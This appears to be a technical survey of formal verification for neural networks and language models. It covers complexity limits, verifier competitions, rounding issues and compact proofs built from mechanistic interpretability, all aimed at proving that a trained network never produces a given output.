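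Theorists can say exactly where training leads in one idealised case, that of infinitely wide networks. With suitable scaling, each weight in a very wide network moves so little during training that the network is almost linear in its weights:

$$f_w(x)\approx f_{w_0}(x)+\nabla f_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where $w_0$ are the starting weights. Arthur Jacot and colleagues worked out this limit in 2018, and it reduces training to linear algebra. The change from the starting function is a weighted sum of $N$ functions, one for each training example, which the architecture and the inputs fix in advance. By the same Pythagorean argument as before, $N$ such functions can capture on average at most a fraction $N/2^n$ of a random parity. With 30 bits and a million examples that is about 0.1%, so in this limit training fails even with exact arithmetic. Real networks have finite width, and their internal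 features can change substantially during training, which the limit rules out. A failure in the limit therefore does not prove that a real network would fail.

### Networks that no algorithm can find

All these limits leave room for a better training method. *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (Colbrook, 2022) summarises a stronger limit, which Colbrook proved with Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen. For some problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but no algorithm can produce them, however much data and computing power it has. A network is stable if tiny changes to the input do not ruin the output. Whether an algorithm exists can also depend on the accuracy required.

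Some optimisation problems have exact solutions that no algorithm can reliably approximate closely. One example is minimising $x_1+a\,x_2$ over $x_1,x_2\ge0$ with $x_1+x_2=1$. If $a$ is slightly above 1, the only solution is $(1,0)$, and if $a$ is slightly below 1, it is $(0,1)$. An algorithm that can request $a$ to as many decimal places as it likes, and keeps receiving 1.000..., has to stop after finitely many digits, when both solutions are still possible. The midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$ is about 0.71 away from each of them, and no other answer guarantees a smaller error.

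Under suitable assumptions, the same researchers constructed provably stable and accurate networks for reconstructing MRI scans, so the impossibility result does not apply to neural networks in general. Like the parity theorem, it applies to a whole family of problems. If a single problem in the family has a good network whose weights have finitely many digits, a trivial program could print those weights, though nobody might know which program it is. The theorem therefore cannot show that a particular trained network is inaccurate or unstable, which requires examining the network itself.

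## Proving that one trained network never gives a certain output

After training, the weights are fixed numbers that a proof about the network can use directly. Some proofs need only a few of them.

### A token that never comes first

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector $h$ with an output vector for each token. Suppose a model has five tokens, two-dimensional vectors and no bias terms, and its output vectors are

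$$(1,0),\quad(-1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(0,-1),\quad(0.2,0.1)$$

The fifth vector is a convex combination of the others, meaning a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to 1:

$$0.45\,(1,0)+0.25\,(-1,0)+0.2\,(0,1)+0.1\,(0,-1)=(0.2,0.1)$$

Multiplying both sides by $h$ gives the same relation between the logits:

$$z_5=0.45\,z_1+0.25\,z_2+0.2\,z_3+0.1\,z_4$$

The fifth logit is an average of the other four, so it never exceeds the largest of them. It equals the largest only when all four are equal, which happens only at $h=(0,0)$. If the program always picks the token with the highest logit and breaks ties in favour of an earlier token, it never outputs the fifth token, whatever the prompt.

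The four weights are a proof of inability that anyone can check by hand. The proof holds for every possible $h$, so it doesn't depend on what the earlier layers do. It covers prompts of any length, chain of thought, and any fine-tuning that leaves the output vectors unchanged. It does not cover sampling from the full distribution, since at $h=(0.4,0.2)$ the fifth token has a probability of 21%, compared with 28% for the first token.

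David Demeter and colleagues drew attention to such tokens in 2020. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, extended the analysis to models with bias terms and searched 150 published models. Their exact test for a token $t$ looks for a vector $h$ that satisfies

$$(w_i-w_t)\cdot h+(b_i-b_t)<0\qquad\text{for every other token } i$$

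where $w$ and $b$ are the output vectors and biases. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. If no $h$ satisfies all the inequalities, the token can never come first. The linear program was slow for large vocabularies, so they first ran a quick search for a suitable $h$ and used the exact test only on the tokens for which the search failed.

None of the seven language models tested, which included GPT-2, had a token that could never be ranked most likely. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from the same collection. Those 13 had 427 such tokens in total, but nearly all were stray characters or other noise, and only two were word stems. The models could still spell words with those stems using other tokens, so a proof that a token is never ranked most likely does not show that the model never writes a word containing it.

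Such tokens are rare because real models have hundreds of dimensions, and a vector in a high-dimensional space seldom lies between the others. Grivas and colleagues expect none in a model with 10,000 tokens, random weights and more than about 30 dimensions.

Bias terms can also make the argument fail. If the fifth token in the example has a bias of 0.1, it has the highest logit when $h$ is close to zero, though only if both coordinates are smaller than 0.15 in size. The model can then output the token only if the earlier layers produce a vector that small for some input, and checking this requires analysing the whole network.

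### Ranges and cases

The simplest way to analyse a whole network is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the computation with a range that must contain it. Take

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. But $f(x)$ is the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1. The bound is too high because the method treats the two terms as independent, although they can never both be positive.

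Splitting the range at zero fixes this. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the sum is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the sum is again at most 1. Together the two cases prove the true bound of 1.

Such a proof is hard because of the number of cases. Each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero), and once we fix the state of every unit, the network is linear and easy to check. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

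A verifier can avoid some of the splitting by using linear formulas as bounds instead of plain numbers. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both terms gives

$$f(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1$$

The $x$ cancels, so this proves the true bound without splitting into cases. The most successful current verifiers work roughly this way. In larger networks, linear bounds also become loose, and the verifier then has to split the problem into cases.

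Interval arithmetic without splitting has limits that no choice of weights can avoid. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels. The network must give each point its correct label, and the proof must show that the label stays the same within a distance $\alpha$ of the point. With at least $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ points (nine for $\alpha=0.5$), interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, even though some of these networks do classify every point correctly within the required distance. Mirman and colleagues also showed that, for ReLU networks of any depth, interval arithmetic fails with only three points if the proofs have to work arbitrarily close to the boundaries between labels.

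A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it accepts. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. When it fails to prove a bound, we do not learn whether any input makes the output exceed it. Checking every combination of ReLU states is sound and complete, but may take far too long. Soundness matters more for an incapability claim, because an unsound verifier might certify a network that does produce the forbidden output. An incomplete verifier only leaves some safe networks without a certificate.

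### Why a short proof may not exist

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a bad input, meaning one within given linear limits whose output falls within other linear limits. An NP-complete problem is in $\mathsf{NP}$ and at least as hard as every other problem in $\mathsf{NP}$. Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, but found gaps in the proof and repaired them.

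The original proof used a bad input as the certificate. A bad input is easy to check if it is short enough to write down, but one gap in the proof was that it did not rule out every bad input having an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on. Given the list, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a matching bad input in polynomial time if there is one. So if any bad input exists, one exists with a manageable number of digits.

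The hardness comes from SAT, since a ReLU network can check the conditions of any SAT problem. Represent true as 1 and false as 0, and let each input of the network range from 0 to 1. For the condition "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", the network computes

$$c=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big)$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs a way to penalise them. The expression $d(x)=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ gives the distance from $x$ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. With $m$ conditions, let the output be

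$$N=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j c_j-\sum_i d(x_i)-m+\tfrac12\Big)$$

If some assignment satisfies all the conditions, every $c_j$ is 1 and every $d(x_i)$ is 0, so the output is 1/2. Now suppose that no assignment does. Take any input and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded input violates some condition, whose $c_j$ is therefore 0 there. Moving back to the original input raises that $c_j$ by at most $\sum_i d(x_i)$, and all the others are at most 1. The expression inside the last ReLU is therefore at most

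$$(m-1)+\sum_i d(x_i)-\sum_i d(x_i)-m+\tfrac12=-\tfrac12$$

and the output is 0. So this network outputs zero on every input exactly when the SAT problem has no solution. Even checking whether a network is the zero function is therefore hard in general.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, one output, and only three different values for the weights and biases. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed upper limit, because that also limits the number of combinations of active and inactive units.

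Proving that there is no bad input is the complementary problem, and it is $\mathsf{coNP}$-complete. $\mathsf{coNP}$ contains the problems for which a "no" answer has a short certificate, which here is the bad input itself. If every true claim of the form "this ReLU network never does that" had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, $\mathsf{NP}$ would equal $\mathsf{coNP}$. Most theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. If they do differ, some true claims of this form have no such proof, and better software cannot change that. A particular network may still have a short proof, as the five-token model does.

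Claims about rates are not easier to prove in general. The average output of $N$ over all inputs is zero exactly when the SAT problem has no solution, so computing such averages accurately enough to tell whether they are zero is also hard.

### Reading the weights

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines such results into a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at the same time. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-completeness, provided that $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$. Agarwal's second argument, which would hold even if $\mathsf{P}=\mathsf{NP}$, is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it has not tried.

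This second argument assumes that the verifier can run the system but cannot look inside it. In Agarwal's example, the system outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and the verifier must decide whether $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Testing inputs outside the gap between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with $\theta=0.04$ from one with $\theta=0.06$. But $\theta$ is the system's only weight, so a verifier who can read it can answer the question without any trials. The proof about the five-token model likewise covers infinitely many vectors without running the model on any of them.

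*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query a model, without access to its weights, may need about as many queries as there are permitted strings. People who can use a model only through a website therefore cannot prove much about what it never does.

### Models without a fixed input length

The NP-completeness result applies to networks with a fixed number of inputs. Transformers can in principle read text of any length, which makes the problem harder. In 2024 Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformer encoders that accept or reject a text without writing anything. They proved that it is undecidable whether such an encoder accepts at least one text, which means that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every encoder. This is because a text can describe the complete run of a computation, and an encoder can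 check that each step is correct. Determining whether the encoder accepts at least one text then requires determining whether a suitable computation exists.

That result assumes numbers of unlimited precision. With fixed-width numbers, as on real hardware, the question becomes decidable, but some versions of it are NEXPTIME-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve those versions. This is proven, whereas for NP-complete problems it is only conjectured.

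For a transformer that runs in a loop, Rice's theorem is a more general obstacle. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose, for example, that a checker could determine whether any given program never prints the word "attack". For any program $P$, we could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and prints "attack" if $P$ finishes. The checker would determine that the new program never prints "attack" exactly when $P$ runs forever. It would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

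Rice's theorem applies to language models with unlimited external memory. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, could simulate a universal Turing machine when a simple program let it read from and write to such a memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and in this system the program is stored in the initial memory. So no algorithm can decide, for every possible initial memory, whether the system will ever output a given word.

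The theorem does not apply to a single pass through a network with a maximum input length and finite precision. Such a pass always finishes, so it cannot simulate a program that might run forever. There are also only finitely many inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all. The same is true of chain of thought within a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. Agarwal treats NP-hardness, not undecidability, as the obstacle for such models. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try, so decidability is of little use.

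Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems, because Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every system. For example, if the program around a model deletes the word "attack" from everything the model writes, the system never outputs that word, however much memory it has.

### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers often do far better than the worst case suggests. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, searches for a bad input while temporarily letting some ReLU units have the wrong output. It repairs these units one at a time, and only when a unit has needed repair several times does it split the search into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, those choices often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

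The researchers tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), and outputs either one of four turns or "clear of conflict". Several of the properties they tested were claims that a network never gives a certain output. One was that a network never gives "clear of conflict" when another fast aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied in just under eight hours, with about 52,000 splits in total. For one network, the researchers tried to prove that it never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The permitted inputs covered almost the whole range, and Reluplex ran out of time.

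Verifiers have competed in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its two developers had created in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The time limit for an ACAS Xu property is now 116 seconds.

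The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the problems involving it only concern whether small changes to a particular image can change the label VGG16 assigns, and some allow changes to just one pixel. Proofs that cover a wide range of situations are mostly about networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu and a set of controllers with two to six inputs.

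Transformers are still difficult to verify. The contest's vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. One benchmark involves language, but its networks have about 4,000 weights and only classify sentences that another model has turned into lists of 30 numbers.

Researchers have tried to verify somewhat larger language models outside the contest. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the 124-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. They tried to certify that a property, such as which token an attention head attends to most, stays the same when the input tokens' vectors change slightly. On the larger version, they certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggests that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Each sample took about 45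 minutes.

By Zhang and colleagues' own calibration, a typical allowed change covers only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified region therefore contains infinitely many vectors but only one actual text, so the result does not cover other prompts. The proofs are also incomplete for results that span several layers, because Zhang and colleagues estimate an error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They have a guaranteed bound for this term, but it is much looser. They found no counterexample to the estimate in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

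*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches GPT-2's scale in a different way. It verifies a claim about how a specially constructed version of the model closes quotation marks, within a declared set of prompts. The proof does not cover the mechanism that the original model learned, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set.

All this is far from a proof that a modern language model never explains how to make a poison. Such a proof would have to cover all prompts of realistic length and thousands of times as many weights, and someone would first have to define what counts as an explanation. The verifiers in the contest work directly on the network's arithmetic, without an account of what the network is doing, although such an account can sometimes remove the need to check many cases separately.

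A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so a wrongly reported proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore contain hidden counterexamples, or SAT problems with known answers, encoded as networks. Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that other software can check. This would remove the need to trust the verifier, though some of those proofs would probably be enormous because of the coNP result.

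### Proofs for real numbers, networks on chips

Most verification methods reason about real numbers, but computers round. Consider

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10^8)+10^8$$

For every $x\ge0$, the terms cancel and the result is exactly 0. But near $10^8$, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so if $x=1$, a computer rounds $x+10^8$ to $10^8$. If it then adds the last two terms first, they cancel and the output is 1. If it works from left to right, it rounds $1-10^8$ to $-10^8$, and the output is 0. So a proof that $g$ always outputs 0, though correct in exact arithmetic, could hold on one computer and fail on another. The order of additions can differ between chips and between software libraries, and most users never see which order is used.

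Verifiers' own calculations have the same problem. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected the calculation when the error exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. A verifier can keep its ranges valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, is floating-point sound on ordinary processors, according to its developers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses exact fractions, but its guarantee does not cover every way hardware might run the network.

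Rounding also makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the required limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because a borderline case may still give a different result on another system.

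Rounding error is much less likely to invalidate a proof with a wide margin. In the five-token model without biases, the winning logit equals the larger of the absolute values of $h$'s coordinates, and the fifth logit is at most 0.3 times as large. Rounding could make the fifth token win only if the error reached 70% of the winning logit, and errors in 32-bit arithmetic are typically less than a millionth of it.

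## How understanding a mechanism shortens a proof

A verifier may have to split a problem into many cases. Someone who knows the network's algorithm can often show that thousands of those cases are equivalent and check only one of them. The result is a compact proof, which is a proof about a trained network that is much shorter than one that runs the network on every input. This line of work began with *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved how accurate some very small transformers are.

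### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers differed only in their random seeds, and each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers could run all $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, so they knew the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

They then worked out how one of the networks does it. The attention score of a number depends almost entirely on its size, and rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets $e^{1.24}\approx 3.4$ times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 39, 40, 39, 39, the 40 gets about $3.4/(3.4+3)=53\%$ of the attention. If the other three numbers are all 30, it gets more than 99.99%.

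The head then copies the number it attends to by giving it a high logit. Attending to a number raises that number's logit by about 22 more than it raises the other numbers' logits on average. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only one sequence in 7,000 contains no larger number. The rest of the network hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part that lets attention depend on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They used summary statistics to confirm the same mechanism in all 151 networks.

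### Turning the mechanism into a proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem about a program $C$, which takes the weights $M$ of any network with this architecture and returns a number:

$$C(M)\le \text{accuracy}(M)\qquad\text{for every choice of weights } M$$

The researchers prove this theorem once, by hand. The second part of the proof is the record of running $C$ on a particular network. If $C$ returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The theorem is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs. Since the theorem holds for all weights, a mistaken interpretation can only make $C$ return a low number, not lead to a false conclusion.

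The simplest $C$ runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. A shorter one uses the way attention combines its inputs. Pick one wrong answer. For a number $t$ in the sequence, let $w_t$ be the exponential of its attention score, and let $v_t$ be how much attending to $t$ favours the right answer over the wrong one. Let $d$ be the corresponding advantage from the direct path, which leads from the last number straight to the output. The right answer beats the wrong one if

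$$\frac{\sum_t w_t v_t}{\sum_t w_t}+d>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_t w_t\,(v_t+d)>0$$

The second form is a plain sum with one term for each number. Suppose the input consists of the largest number, the last number and two others, $a$ and $b$. Its sum is exactly halfway between the sums for the input with $a$ twice and the input with $b$ twice. If the network gets both of those right, it must also get the input with $a$ and $b$ right, so $C$ doesn't need to test that one. $C$ only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most $64^3=262{,}144$. $C$ accounts for the slight effect of order by assuming the worst arrangement. This is the cubic proof, named for the exponent.

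The sub-cubic proofs check only the 4,096 pairs of numbers. This works because the head gives so little attention to numbers well below the largest. Instead of trying each of those numbers, $C$ uses the contribution that would be worst for the right answer. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adds the results, which can give a bound as loose as interval arithmetic does. If one part contributes $y$ and another $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10, the total is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one part into the other before minimising. This would give the exact answer in the example above, and it raises the certified accuracy in the real proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

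This way of treating the unexplained parts is called "pessimal ablation". In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the parts that an explanation leaves out with zeros or average values and check whether the behaviour survives, which tests only one replacement. In a pessimal ablation, they use the values that harm the model's performance most. If the behaviour survives those, it must also survive the values the parts actually take.

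| Proof | Operations | Accuracy certified | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, even if every structural assumption in the proof were true. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs all 64 logits for each of the $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of a few tables, such as the attention score for each pair of numbers.

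The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. The difference in length is far greater for longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

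The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof. Shorter ones generally left less unexplained but certified lower accuracy, as one would expect, because every simplification discards some detail of the real network. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. For example, some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single row repeated 64 times with different scaling, and they certified more accuracy for networks whose tables were closer to this form.

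### How small errors produce an empty bound

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated out the parts with a clear structure, and what remained looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, while a number's score rises by about 7 with each step up in size (both figures are before the model's usual rescaling). The noise is therefore far too small to give the wrong number the higher score.

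But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which is the work that the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. A shorter proof can instead bound the noise in each matrix separately and multiply the bounds. Bounding each matrix by the most it can stretch any vector gives 43, or about six steps. Using the square root of the sum of the squared entries takes less computation but gives 2,732. That is six times the whole range of scores between 0 and 63, so a proof that relied on it could not rule out that the head attends to the wrong number every time.

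Multiplying the bounds allows for the case where each matrix's largest output points in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Unstructured noise hardly ever lines up this way, but a proof can't use that fact unless it treats the noise as random and gives up certainty. The researchers found a better inequality that gave a usable bound in this case, but they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem will be much worse in a model with dozens of layers than in a product of four matrices.

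### Reversing the direction

Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy, whereas an incapability claim needs an upper bound on how often a network succeeds. They do not discuss this use, so what follows extends their method and is not one of their results. Their template allows the extension because $C$ can bound any score from below, including the failure rate. The proof must then assume that every part of the network nobody understands helps it succeed, instead of assuming that those parts hurt its accuracy.

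Suppose an explanation predicts, for each input, a margin $\mu$ by which the successful answer beats the others (negative if it loses), and the unexplained part can change this margin by at most $e$. The network certainly succeeds when $\mu>e$ and certainly fails when $\mu<-e$, so

$$\Pr(\mu>e)\ \le\ \text{success rate}\ \le\ \Pr(\mu\ge -e)$$

A proof of ability uses the left side, and a proof of inability uses the right side. When $e$ is large, the left side falls towards 0 and the right side rises towards 1, so neither rules anything out.

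The cubic proof already shows that the network is bad at finding the smallest number. A network that returns the largest number is not returning the smallest, unless all four are equal, which happens on only 64 of the 16.8 million inputs. Since the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% at finding the largest number, the network finds the smallest at most about 4.7% of the time. But the true error rate is 0.08%, so the bound is nearly 60 times too high.

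The difference between the proven accuracy of 95.3% and the actual 99.92% rarely matters for showing competence, but it matters a great deal if the error is a harmful act. If the network made that error on 4.7% of inputs, a user who tried 100 random inputs would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 8% at the true rate. An attacker would choose inputs deliberately instead of trying them at random. A proof that the network never does something must therefore settle every input. The cubic proof leaves nearly 790,000 unsettled, although the network is wrong on only about 13,000.

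The method is more likely to work when a known mechanism strongly produces an output incompatible with the forbidden one. For example, a model that copies the largest number in a list cannot also return the smallest. The proof then only has to show that the unexplained parts of the model are weaker than that mechanism. Most dangerous abilities have no such mechanism working against them. To prove that a model cannot design a poison, one would have to show that no combination of its parts, understood or not, could do it.

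### Other small networks

The networks in the first experiment had no MLP, which leaves out the hardest part of a transformer to summarise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had established what the MLP does only by trying every pair. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. For a possible answer $c$, the neurons that share a frequency $k$ together approximate

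$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$, which fixes the position of its rectangle.

This makes a proof shorter because the approximation error depends on how closely the rectangles are spaced and how steep the curve is, and one can bound both without choosing $a$, $b$ or $c$. The slope never exceeds 2. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, neighbouring angles are about 0.054 apart on average. If the spacing were perfectly even, the total error could be at most $\pi\times0.054\approx0.17$, compared with a peak value of 0.67. Real spacing is uneven, which loosens the bound, but they still obtained a non-vacuous one in time proportional to the number of weights. It covers the MLP's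 output, not the accuracy of the whole network.

A proof can also help to decide between rival explanations. Two earlier teams had studied networks that must combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. One team thought the network multiplied matrices, while the other thought it sorted the rearrangements into classes called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports additional structure that accounts for both sets of observations, and tests it on 100 networks.

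The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, a single run gives the margin by which it gets every answer right. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than this distance. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. A proof based on the coset explanation certified 0% accuracy for every network.

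For about half of the networks, the new explanation also certified almost nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected these networks, they found that many worked differently than they had proposed. The usual experiments, in which researchers alter parts of a network and watch the effect, might not have revealed this. When they ran such experiments on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be true, the results still supported it.

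Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because translating the explanation into a proof may have lost something. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising, though Jaburi had also worked on the shuffle networks.

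All these proofs needed people to design them by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, outlines how to generate them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers at once as a sum of features from one long list. The proof follows this description through the model and keeps track of the error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$:

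$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau_l$ is the error the layer adds. Part of $\tau_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ is not generally $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Penalising the interactions between features during the crosscoder's training reduced them, raising the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but it also increased the reconstruction error by 20%.

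### Guarantees for circuits

A less ambitious aim is to prove something about one circuit. Researchers usually find circuits by deleting parts of a network and checking on a sample of inputs that the behaviour survives. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a verifier. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with everything outside it fixed at constant values. They require

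$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\qquad\text{for every input } z \text{ in a continuous region}$$

To check this, they place a copy of the circuit next to the network, feed both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. They can also let the parts outside the circuit take any values reachable on inputs from the region, instead of fixed values. In their tests on image classifiers, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

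They also ask what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible, and use a toy network to show why this is hard to define. The network has two binary inputs and combines six parts by exclusive or, written $\oplus$. The first part is $x_2$, the second and third are both $x_1$, the fourth and fifth are both $x_1\oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0. Identical parts cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The first three parts form a circuit that also computes $x_2$. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing the second and third together does not, because the first part computes $x_2$ alone. The second and fourth parts, $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$, form another correct circuit that doesn't use the first part at all. Finding and disabling a circuit that performs a task therefore does not prove that the network is incapable of the task, because it may have another way to do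 it.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. It observes that the circuit researchers find for a concept, such as an African crocodile, depends strongly on which example images they use, and it gives a method whose results are provably stable. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and the work of Hadad and colleagues are still confined to small models.

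Claims of certification for larger models need careful reading. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, splits a transformer into its layers, or blocks, builds a substitute for each, and issues a certificate of how closely the two agree. A theorem, which Andric checked with the proof assistant Lean, then combines the errors. If substitute $i$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon_i$, and block $j$ magnifies differences by at most $L_j$, the whole model is off by at most

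$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}L_j$$

If each of 22 blocks could double a difference, an error in the first could grow by a factor of about two million. The theorem is sound, but it requires an error bound $\varepsilon_i$ that holds for every input. Andric measured the errors only on particular prompts, and the basic test on GPT-2 used just two. The substitutes are also copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so their close agreement mainly confirms that the copying worked. They do not simplify the network, so they cannot shorten a proof about it.

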